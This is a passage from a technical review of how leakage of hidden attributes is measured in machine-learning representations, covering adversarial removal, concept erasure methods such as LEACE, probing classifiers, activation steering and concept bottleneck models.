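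When the data was skewed so that race correlated with sentiment, the attacker reached 60.6% after training against one standard adversary. Larger adversaries raised this to between 63.8% and 69.4%, and using five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%.

### Why the adversary's score is misleading

The encoder only has to defeat the current version of the adversary, which can take very little. As an extreme example, let the code be a single number z = s·c, where c is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and s is a weight the encoder learns. The adversary multiplies z by its own weight w and answers "present" if the result is positive. It is right whenever w and s have the same sign.

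Each adversary update moves w in the direction of s, and each encoder update, under gradient reversal, moves s in the direction of −w. If both take equal and very small steps, w² + s² stays constant, so the pair (w, s) moves around a circle. The adversary is right on two quarters of the circle and wrong on the other two. If the circle is small, it is right about half the time. But unless training stops where s is exactly zero, z reveals the concept completely, and an attacker can learn the sign of s and predict the concept correctly every time.

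In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the adversary's accuracy fluctuated around 50% instead of swinging between 0% and 100% as in this example. But their attacker had the same advantage as the one here, because the model it attacked was no longer changing and it could train until it fitted that model well.

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that an adversary, like any trained classifier, gives no upper bound on the leakage. The encoder also learns from an imperfect adversary's gradients, which may point in an unhelpful direction. This may be why larger adversaries helped so unevenly, since a larger network is useful only if its training also keeps pace with changes in the encoder.

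Moyer and colleagues reimplemented an adversarial method that Xie and colleagues had published in 2017, and used it to try to remove gender from census records of about 45,000 people. The encoder and adversary became stuck at a point where the adversary couldn't predict gender. A new classifier then predicted it with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the majority. By Fano's inequality, the codes contained at least 0.40 bits of information about gender, out of a possible 0.91.

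Moyer and colleagues instead propose a method without an adversary, which trains the encoder to reduce an upper bound on the mutual information between its codes and gender. The formula for the bound contains a constant, the uncertainty about a record given the person's gender, whose value is unknown. They drop the constant because it doesn't affect training, but without it a tester can't use the bound to work out how many bits about gender remain in the codes. To test for what remained, they used new classifiers, which still predicted gender from the codes with 77.6% accuracy.

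### How much attackers recover, and at what cost

Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues had reported. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, also found much more leakage, and they attribute the difference to how it was measured. Xie and colleagues had used logistic regression, a weaker classifier than the adversary their encoder had already learned to defeat. Song and Shmatikov used an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary and trained it on half as many examples as the model, each labelled with the attribute.

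| Data and task | Hidden attribute | Majority guess | Attacker before removal | Attacker after removal | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 90.4%, 90.2% |
| Scenes: indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 91.4%, 90.8% |
| Tweets: author's age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 76.2%, 58.0% |
| Cropped heads: identity | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 77.3%, 52.0% |

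Removal brought the attacker close to the majority guess only in the last row, and there the model lost a third of its accuracy on its own task. For the tweets, performance on the task fell sharply, and the attacker could still often identify the author among 151 people. Stronger adversarial training didn't reliably help here either, and for the faces it increased the attacker's accuracy.

Adversarial removal also needs training examples with different values of the attribute. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so an adversary had no variation in race to learn from. When they fed faces of four races to these models, attackers still predicted race from the representations with 60.8% to 62.0% accuracy, almost the same as for a model trained on all four races.

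### Attackers on image generators' codes

Several image generators split a picture into a class code, such as which car it shows, and a content code, such as the angle of view, so a user can draw one car from another car's angle. Gabbay and Hoshen (2019), in *Demystifying Inter-Class Disentanglement*, tested whether the content codes of earlier generators still identified the class. They trained a classifier to name the car from the content code alone, using a dataset of 183 car models on which guessing is right less than 1% of the time. The classifier was right 91% of the time for an adversarial method by Szabó and colleagues, 77% for ML-VAE, which has no adversary, and 26% for DrNet, whose discriminator tries to tell whether two content codes come from the same class.

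DrNet's result depended on the data, which shows that a method can pass this test on one dataset and fail it on another. On SmallNorb, a set of photographs of toys, the classifier did no better than chance on DrNet's content codes but scored 90% on ML-VAE's.

Gabbay and Hoshen's own method, LORD, first trains a generator without an encoder. It gives each image a random content code and each class one shared code, and adjusts these codes directly as the generator trains. It also adds noise to the content codes to limit how much information they can carry. It then trains encoders to produce such codes for new images. The random content codes start with no class information, whereas even an untrained encoder passes some on, which training then has to remove. The classifier scored at chance on LORD's content codes for the cars, the toys and a set of celebrity faces. Its high scores on other methods'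 codes show that it could detect this kind of leak, but it may miss other kinds.

The leak was hard to see in the pictures. When Gabbay and Hoshen used ordinary encoders from the start, the error in redrawing a car from another car's angle was 0.082, compared with 0.078 for the full method and 0.095 for DrNet. But a classifier could identify the car from this version's content codes 92% of the time. Someone judging by the pictures would have ranked this version above DrNet, even though DrNet's codes leaked far less.

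*D-LORD for Motion Stylization* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor for human movement but uses a much weaker test. One code represents the person or emotion and another the action, such as jumping. To check whether the person's code also encoded the action, Gupta and colleagues applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds directions that separate the averages of labelled groups. They plotted the codes in two dimensions, coloured by action, saw no clusters and concluded that the code contained no information about the action.

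The plot can't support that conclusion. With 11 actions, the analysis can produce up to ten directions, and the plot shows only two. The analysis also misses any pattern in which the groups have the same average, as in the XOR example. In one of their datasets, the codes for each person lie about 0.002 from that person's average and at least 0.22 from anyone else's. Any information about the action would have to be in those small offsets, which are hard to judge by eye. Gupta and colleagues give no accuracy for this test. The person's code may well contain no information about the action, but training a classifier as Gabbay and Hoshen did would have given better evidence.

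### Gene-expression data in 2026

Recent work still shows a gap between adversary and attacker. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity. They used an adversary to remove information about sex, tissue, measuring equipment and source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two encoder updates. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, and its predictions correlated less and less with the true attributes.

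A logistic regression trained on the finished representation still recovered considerable information about the attributes, even though the earlier results had suggested that the removal was successful. This classifier was simpler than the adversary, which had several layers, so greater capacity can't explain its success. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversarial penalty grew, so the training had removed part of the information.

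Paul and colleagues give two possible reasons. The adversary may have had too little capacity, or the attribute may be statistically related to age, in which case an encoder cannot remove every trace of it without also losing some of what predicts age. A better adversary would not fix the second problem. Elazar and Goldberg had ruled out this second explanation in their main experiments by balancing the data, so the attacker's success there came from a failure of the removal itself.

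### Leakage as the score of the strongest attacker

Face recognition systems store a vector for each person, called a template, and compare new photographs with it. These templates also reveal gender and ethnicity. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing one such attribute from templates and defines leakage as the success of the strongest attacker. The attacker has labelled templates of some people and must predict the attribute for others. They must be different people because a template that identifies a person perfectly can't be independent of that person's gender, and an attacker who already had a labelled template of the same person could simply match the two.

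TEMPER itself uses an adversary, but with two changes that address the problems described above. It rewards the transformation for making the adversary's predictions uncertain rather than wrong. It also keeps templates from the last 256 training batches and continues to train the adversary on them, so that the transformation can't hide an attribute by returning to an earlier encoding that the adversary no longer detects. In TEMPER's experiments, keeping these templates changed the leakage by less than half a point.

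Öztürk and colleagues report no leakage figure from the adversary, and one of their experiments shows that such a figure can be too low. In a variant of the method tested at four penalty strengths, the adversary's accuracy on gender was at most 51.8%, while a new attacker scored at least 62.2% on the same models. The gap may be partly because the adversary in this variant received a noisy version of each template, while the attacker received the stored one.

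The researchers train four kinds of attacker on the finished templates and take the highest score as the measure of leakage. The attackers are a neural network with four hidden layers, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour vote and a support vector machine with a nonlinear kernel. The choice of attacker can decide the result. For example, after closed-form linear erasure, logistic regression scored 48.0% on gender, while the neural network scored 96.0%. Taking the highest of several noisy scores slightly exaggerates leakage, so the researchers count gender scores up to 52.5% as near chance. By this standard, TEMPER reached near-chance leakage while still recognising 82.4% of matching faces, compared with 97.6% without removal. Both rates are for a setting that wrongly accepts one non-matching pair in a thousand.

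Leakage scores must be reported with recognition rates, because a method can defeat every attacker by making the templates useless for recognition. Two earlier methods reached near-chance leakage at settings where they recognised fewer than 0.1% of matching faces. Even shortening the templates to 22 numbers, without using gender labels, reduced gender leakage from 96.0% to 58.4%, while recognition fell to 82.3%. Öztürk and colleagues therefore credit a removal method only if its recognition rate is higher than that of plain shortening at the same leakage.

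### When the attacker fails too

An attacker that fails is, like the adversary, only one classifier, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Öztürk and colleagues trained a deep network without rescaling its inputs or weighting the two genders equally, and on some tightly clustered templates it assigned every face to the majority gender. They made both steps standard for all their attackers.

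An attacker that partly succeeds can still miss much of the information in a representation. Song and Shmatikov first predicted race from censored representations of faces with 53.3% accuracy. They then trained a separate network to predict race directly and learned a transformation from the censored representations to that network's internal features. An attacker using the transformed representations reached 59.4%, close to the 62.2% achieved before any removal. For scene types, the same procedure raised accuracy from 12.6% to 19.7%. The transformation uses only the censored representation as input, so it can't have added information and can only have made the existing information easier to use.

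Measured leakage also depends on the attacker's training data. Öztürk and colleagues trained their main attackers on one collection of faces and tested them on others. They then split each test collection into halves with no person in common, and trained new attackers on one half to attack the other. For gender, one TEMPER setting that had been near chance now leaked 53.6%, just above their threshold, while another stayed below it. For ethnicity, where chance is 25% and the threshold 27.5%, every setting they tested this way exceeded the threshold, and in one case leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. They therefore claim near-chance leakage for ethnicity only against attackers trained on the original collection.

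## Linear and nonlinear probes of internal representations

The attackers in the previous section worked on encoders trained to hide a concept, but the same test works on any layer of any model. A researcher records the layer's vector for each labelled input, trains a new classifier on these vectors, and measures its accuracy on held-out inputs.

Much of this work uses one dataset of about 400,000 short biographies, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. BERT, an early language model, turns each biography into a vector of 768 numbers. A probe, in this case a small neural network, can predict gender from these vectors with 99.4% accuracy, while always guessing "male" is right about 53.7% of the time. After editing the vectors, researchers compare the probe's new accuracy with both figures.

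When an edit should keep information related to the concept, it is also useful to compare the probe's accuracy with how well that information alone predicts the concept. Most nurses are women, so a vector that reveals someone's occupation also reveals something about gender, whatever else an edit removes. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, measured this effect for toxic prompts. A prompt's topic alone predicted whether it was toxic 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An edit that fully preserves the topic therefore can't push a good probe's accuracy below 71.4%.

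### Linear erasure

Ravfogel, Elazar and others introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes the component along that classifier's weights from every vector. It repeats these steps because a new classifier can often still predict the concept using another direction.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a formula. It proves that a representation is linearly guarded, meaning no linear predictor of the concept beats a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average vector. This holds for all convex losses, including log loss.

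If all classes have the same average vector, then under a convex loss no linear predictor does better than one that gives every input the same output. This is because a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class's average vector, and spreading the outputs around that average can't lower the expected loss. The converse holds for log loss. If a constant guess is already the best linear predictor, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight must be zero there, which forces the class averages to be equal.

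LEACE makes the averages equal with the edit

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average of all vectors. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the two class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix. Among all edits of the form Px + b that achieve linear guardedness, this one moves the vectors least in mean squared distance.

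Suppose each biography's vector has two numbers, the first for occupation and the second for gender, and four kinds of biography are equally common.

| Biography | Vector | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (1, −1) |

The women average (0, 2) and the men (0, −2). The formula replaces the second number with the negative of the first, so male and female nurses end up with the same vector, and the occupation is still readable. This removes all the information about gender in this small example, but in general LEACE only makes the averages equal. The two classes in the earlier XOR code already have equal averages, so LEACE would leave that code unchanged and it would still determine the concept.

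On BERT's biographies, LEACE brought logistic regression down to chance on gender. An occupation classifier lost little, scoring 77.3% compared with 79.3% before.

### What nonlinear probes recover afterwards

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) applied LEACE to three sets of vectors and then trained neural networks from a standard software library to recover the concept.

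| Vectors | Concept | Chance | Probe before LEACE | Probe after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (BERT) | Gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Single words (GloVe) | Gender | 50% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Tweets (DeepMoji) | Race, inferred from dialect | 50% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

LEACE removed only one or two dimensions from vectors with 300 or 768. By Fano's inequality, the 98.6% accuracy on biographies means at least 0.89 of the roughly 1 bit of information about gender remained. The guarantee against linear classifiers still held, but it barely limited how much a small neural network could recover.

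Ravfogel and colleagues studied another way around linear guardedness, which is to train a second linear classifier on the guarded vectors for a different task. If that classifier only answers yes or no, its answers can't leak the concept. Any guess about the concept based on such an answer is itself a linear rule applied to the vector, and guardedness means that no linear rule predicts the concept usefully. Their proof covers predictors that can output only two fixed probabilities.

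The argument fails with four classes, as in Ravfogel and colleagues' earlier example with one cluster in each quadrant of a plane. A four-class linear model scores each quadrant by adding or subtracting each coordinate and multiplying the result by a weight α. At the point (1, 1), the scores are 2α for the correct quadrant, 0 for its two neighbours and −2α for the opposite one. With α = 3, the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the correct quadrant a probability of 99.5%. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a linear model can recover the concept in this way whenever straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain one value of the concept.

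A language model's linear output layer chooses among thousands of words, so it is unsafe to assume, as earlier researchers did, that it cannot recover a linearly erased concept. But the proof constructs the leaking classifier by hand, and ordinary training may not produce one. Belrose and colleagues' results hint that training can restore some of the concept. They measured the gap between women and men in how often an occupation classifier correctly identified people who had a given occupation. Erasure cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised it to 0.158.

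### Erasing against nonlinear probes

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) describes an early attempt to go beyond linear erasure. A kernel compares two vectors as if they were mapped into a higher-dimensional space, where a curved boundary can become flat. The method erased gender from word vectors in that space and trained a network to map the result back to the original space. When a classifier used the same polynomial kernel and settings as the erasure, it predicted gender with 59% accuracy on average. A classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the erasure used.

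Newer methods are designed to match whole distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, projects the vectors so that those for men and women are distributed as similarly as possible, and the user chooses how many dimensions to keep. With 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, their neural networks predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, but occupation accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions, gender and occupation accuracy were both 54.1%.

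In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used a wider set of attackers. Their method, Obliviator, reduces a kernel-based measure of dependence between the vector and the concept in many small steps. They attacked the result with three training runs of a neural network and seven settings of a support vector machine, and reported the highest score. The attackers could still predict gender or race 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier methods, but only close to chance after Obliviator.

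One trial by Akbari and colleagues shows why the choice of attackers matters. After erasure in a single step, the neural networks scored at chance, but a support vector machine reached about 80%. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the networks, the networks also scored about 80%. They concluded that the networks had failed at first because the unreduced vectors were hard to train on.

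Simai and colleagues train an encoder and a decoder that receives the concept separately, as in the face editor, but penalise statistical dependence directly instead of using a discriminator. On BERT representations of biographies, their vectors allowed about 74% accuracy on occupation when gender accuracy was about 56%. At the same level of erasure, Obliviator allowed about 61% with occupation labels and 56% without them. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse.

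The main attacker was a neural network, but other kinds of classifier were sometimes more accurate. On one set of tweets, where chance was 50.1%, a network slightly smaller than the main attacker predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, a support vector machine with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%.

They also tested for dependence without training a classifier. They computed their dependence measure on held-out tweets, shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how large the measure gets by chance, and checked whether the real value was in the top 5%. They repeated this on 20 separate samples, so if nothing had leaked, about one in 20 should have passed the threshold. None passed with 1,000 tweets per sample, so a tester who stopped there would have found no leak, but four passed with 2,000 and 13 passed with 5,000.

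Simai and colleagues prove that their encoder removes only the concept if its output is independent of the concept and the decoder rebuilds the input exactly. The proof assumes this independence, but the test with 5,000 tweets shows that the trained encoder's output isn't independent of the concept.

Predicted occupations can also reveal gender that probes have missed. For Obliviator on BERT's vectors for the biographies, Akbari and colleagues report that the shares of men and women a classifier assigns to each occupation differed by an average of 2.04 percentage points before erasure and 1.47 after it. Over 28 occupations, the remaining differences add up to 41 points. If men and women were equally common, someone who saw only the predicted occupations could guess gender correctly 60% of the time. With the dataset's actual mix, the figure is at least 56%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing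 "male". If these were the same vectors on which the probes scored near chance, as seems likely, the probes missed part of the leak.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier and leave other information undamaged. In the worst case, a vector could carry the concept in encrypted form.

### Probes that do the work themselves

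A probe's high score can also be misleading. Words recur, so a large probe trained to predict parts of speech can memorise that "dog" is a noun and use the model's vector only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed control tasks to measure this. They gave each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, and found that probes with a hidden layer were much less selective than linear ones, although both were about equally accurate on real parts of speech. We would learn little about how the model represents grammar from a probe that scored 95% on real tags and 90% on random ones.

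This objection matters less for leakage, because high accuracy on new inputs proves a leak however the probe achieved it. For example, a vector that identifies the word "dog" also leaks that the word is usually a noun. Control tasks are more useful for testing whether the model represents a property in its own right or the probe infers it from other information.

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed evaluating probes by description length, which reflects how hard a concept is to learn as well as the final accuracy. In their setup, a sender has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver has only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides retrain the same probe on all the labels sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next block, the fewer bits are needed to encode it. The total number of bits is small if the probe can learn the concept from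 few examples.

Saillenfest and Lemberger report that the description length of 100,000 gender labels rose from 2.7 kilobits with BERT's original vectors to 15.7 kilobits after LEACE. The probe's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but gender had become almost six times as hard to learn as measured by description length.

The measure is harder to interpret after stronger erasure. Sending 100,000 binary labels without the vectors takes at most 100 kilobits, yet the reported length is 193.5 for LEOPARD with 50 dimensions and 236.9 for FaRM, an earlier nonlinear method. The probe's predictions were apparently worse than none, probably because it often assigned high probability to the wrong label. FaRM's longer description suggests better erasure than LEOPARD's, but probes also predicted gender more accurately after FaRM (58.8%) than after LEOPARD (54.1%). Accuracy is probably the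 better guide in this range.

### Probes that use a correlated feature

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that a probe may use other features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. The four kinds of biography in the table above illustrate how. The second number in each vector always identifies the gender, so a probe doesn't need the occupation. But linear classifiers are often trained to find the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. A boundary that uses only the second number is 1 unit from the female nurses and male surgeons, while one that uses the sum of both numbers is 1.41 units from all four groups. A probe trained this way therefore uses occupation as well, although occupation and gender are unrelated in these data.

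Kumar and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the other feature separates the classes among the examples closest to the ideal boundary. Their proof assumes that the concept and the main task occupy separate parts of the vector, which should make probing easier.

In the example, the first round of nullspace projection removes the sum of the two numbers. Female nurses and male surgeons both become (0, 0), so their vectors no longer show occupation. Female surgeons become (−2, 2) and male nurses (2, −2), which still reveals their gender. A second round turns every vector into (0, 0). In Kumar and colleagues' experiments on four datasets, the projection harmed the main task more as the task became more correlated with the concept, until the task classifier was guessing at random. LEACE avoids this failure in the example because it uses class averages instead of a trained boundary.

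If a probe still predicts gender after erasure, the leak may come entirely from occupation information, which the designer wanted to keep. Predicting gender from the occupation labels alone would show how much of the probe's score occupation could explain.

### Decodable but unused

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the concept. Elazar, Ravfogel and others (2021) proposed amnesic probing to test whether it does. They erased a concept from one layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They erased the concept with nullspace projection, which can remove much more than the concept.

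Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT for parts of speech. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than guessing the most common part of speech. The projection damaged BERT's predictions most at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, had only a mild effect up to layer 8, and did the most damage at layer 11. Linear probes, however, detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. The layers where the information is easiest to decode are therefore not the ones where BERT depends on it most.

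They then erased parts of speech from every layer of larger language models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the error was 0.69 both before erasure and after removing the same number of random directions. It rose to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method with the same linear guarantee. SAL must have damaged other features, and LEACE may have too, so 1.73 could overstate how much the model relies on parts of speech. The figure could also understate that reliance, because the model may still use nonlinear information that LEACE left behind.

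Whether unused information matters depends on the claim under test. Someone who obtains a stored face template can extract gender from it even if the recognition system never uses gender. If the claim is that an image generator can't draw dogs, a successful probe for "dog" is only a reason to test further.

### Where outputs and probes disagree

Simai and colleagues ran both kinds of test on language models that they had steered by changing activations during generation, without permanently editing the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding a fixed direction to the final layer's activations lowered the toxicity score of the generated text from 0.163 to 0.076. A probe trained on the original activations classified 99.4% of the altered toxic activations as non-toxic. But new probes trained on the altered activations identified the originally toxic prompts 100% of the time, compared with 86.8% without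 steering.

Adding the same direction to every activation can't make toxicity easier to detect, because it shifts them all equally. For the probe test, Simai and colleagues presumably altered only the activations of toxic prompts, which would make those prompts easier to distinguish from the rest.

They found a similar disagreement for gender in Llama-2-7B, where they steered the model's continuations of biographies towards the other gender. MiMiC, in the table below, changes one group of activations to match the average and covariance of the other.

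| Steering method | Words for the original gender in the text | New probe's accuracy on the original gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 78.1% |
| Adding a direction | 3 | 99.3% |
| MiMiC | 0 | 89.1% |
| Simai and colleagues' decoder | 0 | 63.3% |

The decoder removed the most information about gender, but it also damaged the text. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model, rose from 2.28 to 8.97.

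Probe results also depend on what the attacker knows. In the toxicity experiment, new probes scored 71.3% on activations altered by MiMiC, about the accuracy that topic alone allows. MiMiC's edit is reversible. After Simai and colleagues used the known formula to undo it, the probes scored 84.9%, almost as high as without steering.

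## Leakage tests where the right answer is known

A probe's failure on real data is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much information there was to find. Researchers can avoid this problem by building test cases with known answers. For example, they can make data in which a concept gives no information about a label, so a model that uses only the concept can do no better than guess. Most of these cases come from research on concept bottleneck models.

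### Named concepts and soft values

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two steps. In a model that identifies birds, the first network, called the encoder, uses a photograph to give a value to each concept on a fixed list, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak". The second network, called the head, predicts the species from those values alone. Koh and others set out the current form of the design in 2020. A user can see which concepts a prediction rests on and correct a wrong value, which may change the prediction. Researchers call this an intervention.

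A concept's value can be hard, meaning 0 or 1, or soft, which usually means a probability such as 0.73. With soft values, the head receives the number itself. This lets the value represent the model's uncertainty, but a decimal number can also hold far more information than a 0 or 1.

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) uses four clusters of points in a plane to show how the extra information gets in. The soft values below assume that the encoder applies the sigmoid function directly to a point's height to get a probability.

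| Centre of cluster | True concept | Label | Soft value | Hard value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

Each concept value occurs equally often with each label, so the concept gives no information about the label. But the four soft values are all different, and together they determine the label. Although the encoder is trained to predict only the concept, its soft values leak the label because they encode both which side of the dividing line a point is on and how far it is from the line.

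Lockhart and colleagues used a vote among the three nearest training examples as the head, because a network might have failed to train properly. Its accuracy on the label was 85.6% with soft values and 49.5% with hard ones. In a second dataset, where no point had the concept, accuracy was 98.1% with soft values and 47.4% with hard ones. These are averages over 20 runs. Single runs with soft values on the first dataset ranged from 64.2% to 96.2%, so one run could have been very misleading about the size of the leak.

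Training the encoder and the head together encourages leakage. The joint loss is λ times the error on the concepts plus the error on the label, so when λ is small, improving the head's label predictions lowers the loss more than matching the concepts does. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. With λ above about 10, the models often predicted the label poorly.

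### Bottlenecks in image generators

Ismail and colleagues put a concept bottleneck inside image generators. A list of named concepts can't describe a whole picture, so they added a part called the unknown concepts to represent everything else. It serves the same purpose as the latent code in the face editor, and has the same weakness if it also records a named concept such as "smiling".

In Ismail and colleagues' layer, each named concept has two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", which the network computes for each picture. The layer mixes the two in proportion to the concept's predicted probability and passes the mixture on. To keep the named concepts out of the unknown part, the training loss penalises the cosine similarity between each mixture and the unknown vector. The similarity is zero when the two vectors are at right angles.

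Vectors at right angles can carry the same information. Suppose the mixture for "smiling" is (1, 0) for a smiling face and (−1, 0) for any other, while the unknown vector is (0, 1) for a smiling face and (0, −1) for any other. The cosine similarity is zero for every picture, so the penalty is zero, even though the unknown vector reveals exactly which faces are smiling.

Ismail and colleagues mainly checked the finished pictures. They collected generated pictures in which a classifier did not detect the target concept, switched the concept on in the bottleneck, and counted how often the classifier then detected it. For eight facial attributes, their version of a generative adversarial network succeeded 25.6% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the better of two standard methods. This score is useful for comparing methods but, as with the face editor, it can't show whether a failure comes from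 leakage or from poor drawing. It also doesn't measure what else changed in the picture.

In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues add a bottleneck to a pretrained generator. It holds two numbers for each yes-or-no concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", plus 40 unnamed numbers for everything else. During training they swap the two numbers for a randomly chosen concept, leave the 40 unnamed numbers unchanged, and penalise the network unless a classifier detects the intended change in the picture. They write that this "implicitly encourages" the unnamed numbers not to encode the named concepts.

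That penalty acts on the pictures, so it can train the network to ignore information about smiling in the 40 numbers without necessarily removing it. Kulkarni and colleagues score the result with concept classifiers separate from those used in training. The bottleneck's concept values agreed with these classifiers 86.6% of the time, and interventions succeeded 47.3% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Ismail and colleagues' method. Neither figure shows whether a classifier could predict "smiling" from the 40 numbers. Training a new classifier on those numbers, as Gabbay and Hoshen did with content codes, would test that directly.

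### Odd and even digits

The best-known test with a known answer uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Mahinpei and others devised it in 2021, and Marconato, Passerini and Teso repeated it in *GlanceNets* (2022). They taught an encoder two concepts, "4" and "5", using only pictures of those two digits. They then trained a linear classifier to tell odd from even among the other eight digits, using the two concept values. Since none of these pictures shows a 4 or a 5, the values would be the same for every picture if they recorded only those two concepts, and accuracy would be 50%.

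Marconato and colleagues define leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so guessing scores 0% and a classifier that is always right, or always wrong, scores 100%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored about 28%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 64%.

They attribute the leak to a change in the data between training and testing. The encoder was trained without any 3s or 9s and learned only to place pictures along a line from "4" to "5". A new digit's position on that line depends on its shape, which is related to which digit it is. They argue that more labelled 4s and 5s would not help, and could make the leak worse by tying the encoder's values more closely to the shapes of those digits.

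The researchers' own model, GlanceNet, scored about 2% for leakage, and they describe it as leak-proof. The low score comes mostly from its rejection step. GlanceNet rejects pictures that look unlike its training data. It rejected about 85% of the test digits, and the researchers entered a random guess for each one. Without the rejection step, the same design leaked about 30%, and random guesses on 85% of the pictures would alone reduce that to 4.5%. The values computed for the rejected digits probably still separate odd from even. GlanceNet may therefore be safe for a user who sees only its accepted predictions, but someone who can read its internal values could still find the leak.

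The right answer is even clearer in a second experiment by Marconato and colleagues. They taught the encoder the shape, size and rotation of simple drawn shapes whose position was almost fixed. In the test pictures the position varied, and the task was to say whether the shape was close to a certain point. Shape, size and rotation give no information about position, yet the bottleneck model had a leakage score of 80% (90% accuracy) and GlanceNet without rejection had one of 98% (99% accuracy).

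The right answer can be higher than chance. Lockhart and colleagues used the concepts "3" and "4" and first removed both digits from the data, so the correct value of each concept was always "absent". Accuracy at telling odd digits from even ones was 67.3% with soft values and 50.5% with hard ones. They then put the two digits back. Someone who knows only whether a digit is a 3, a 4 or neither would be right about all the 3s and 4s, which make up about a fifth of the pictures, and would have to guess on the rest, for an accuracy of about 60%. Hard values gave 59.6% and soft values 64.2%. Without this calculation, a tester might have mistaken the hard values' 9.6 points above 50% for leakage.

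### Putting a number on leakage

Accuracy on a specially built task shows that a model leaks, but researchers also want to measure how much a model leaks on its ordinary task. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the label, c the true concepts and ĉ the encoder's values for them. This is the amount by which the encoder's values reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the true concepts. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict the label from c and another to predict it from c and ĉ together. The estimate is the first classifier's average log loss on new examples minus the second's.

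The formula also defines leakage, and researchers don't all agree with that definition. To express doubt without soft values, Lockhart and colleagues recommend running the encoder many times with some of its units randomly switched off and averaging the hard answers. In one of their datasets, the concept can't be determined for any point with label 0, so doubt about the concept is a strong sign of that label. Using the averaged answers raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%. They treat this as a proper use of uncertainty, but under Makonnen and colleagues' formula it would be leakage, because the averaged value gives information about the label that the true concept doesn't.

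To test their measure, Makonnen and colleagues generated data with a controlled leak. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. The first b features determined the true concepts, and the rest fed into both the encoder's values and the label as leaked information. As b grows, fewer features are left to leak, so the estimate should fall. They tried 30 values of b in each setting and averaged five runs per value. They didn't calculate the true leakage for any b, so the experiment can show whether the estimate moves in the right direction, but not whether its size is right.

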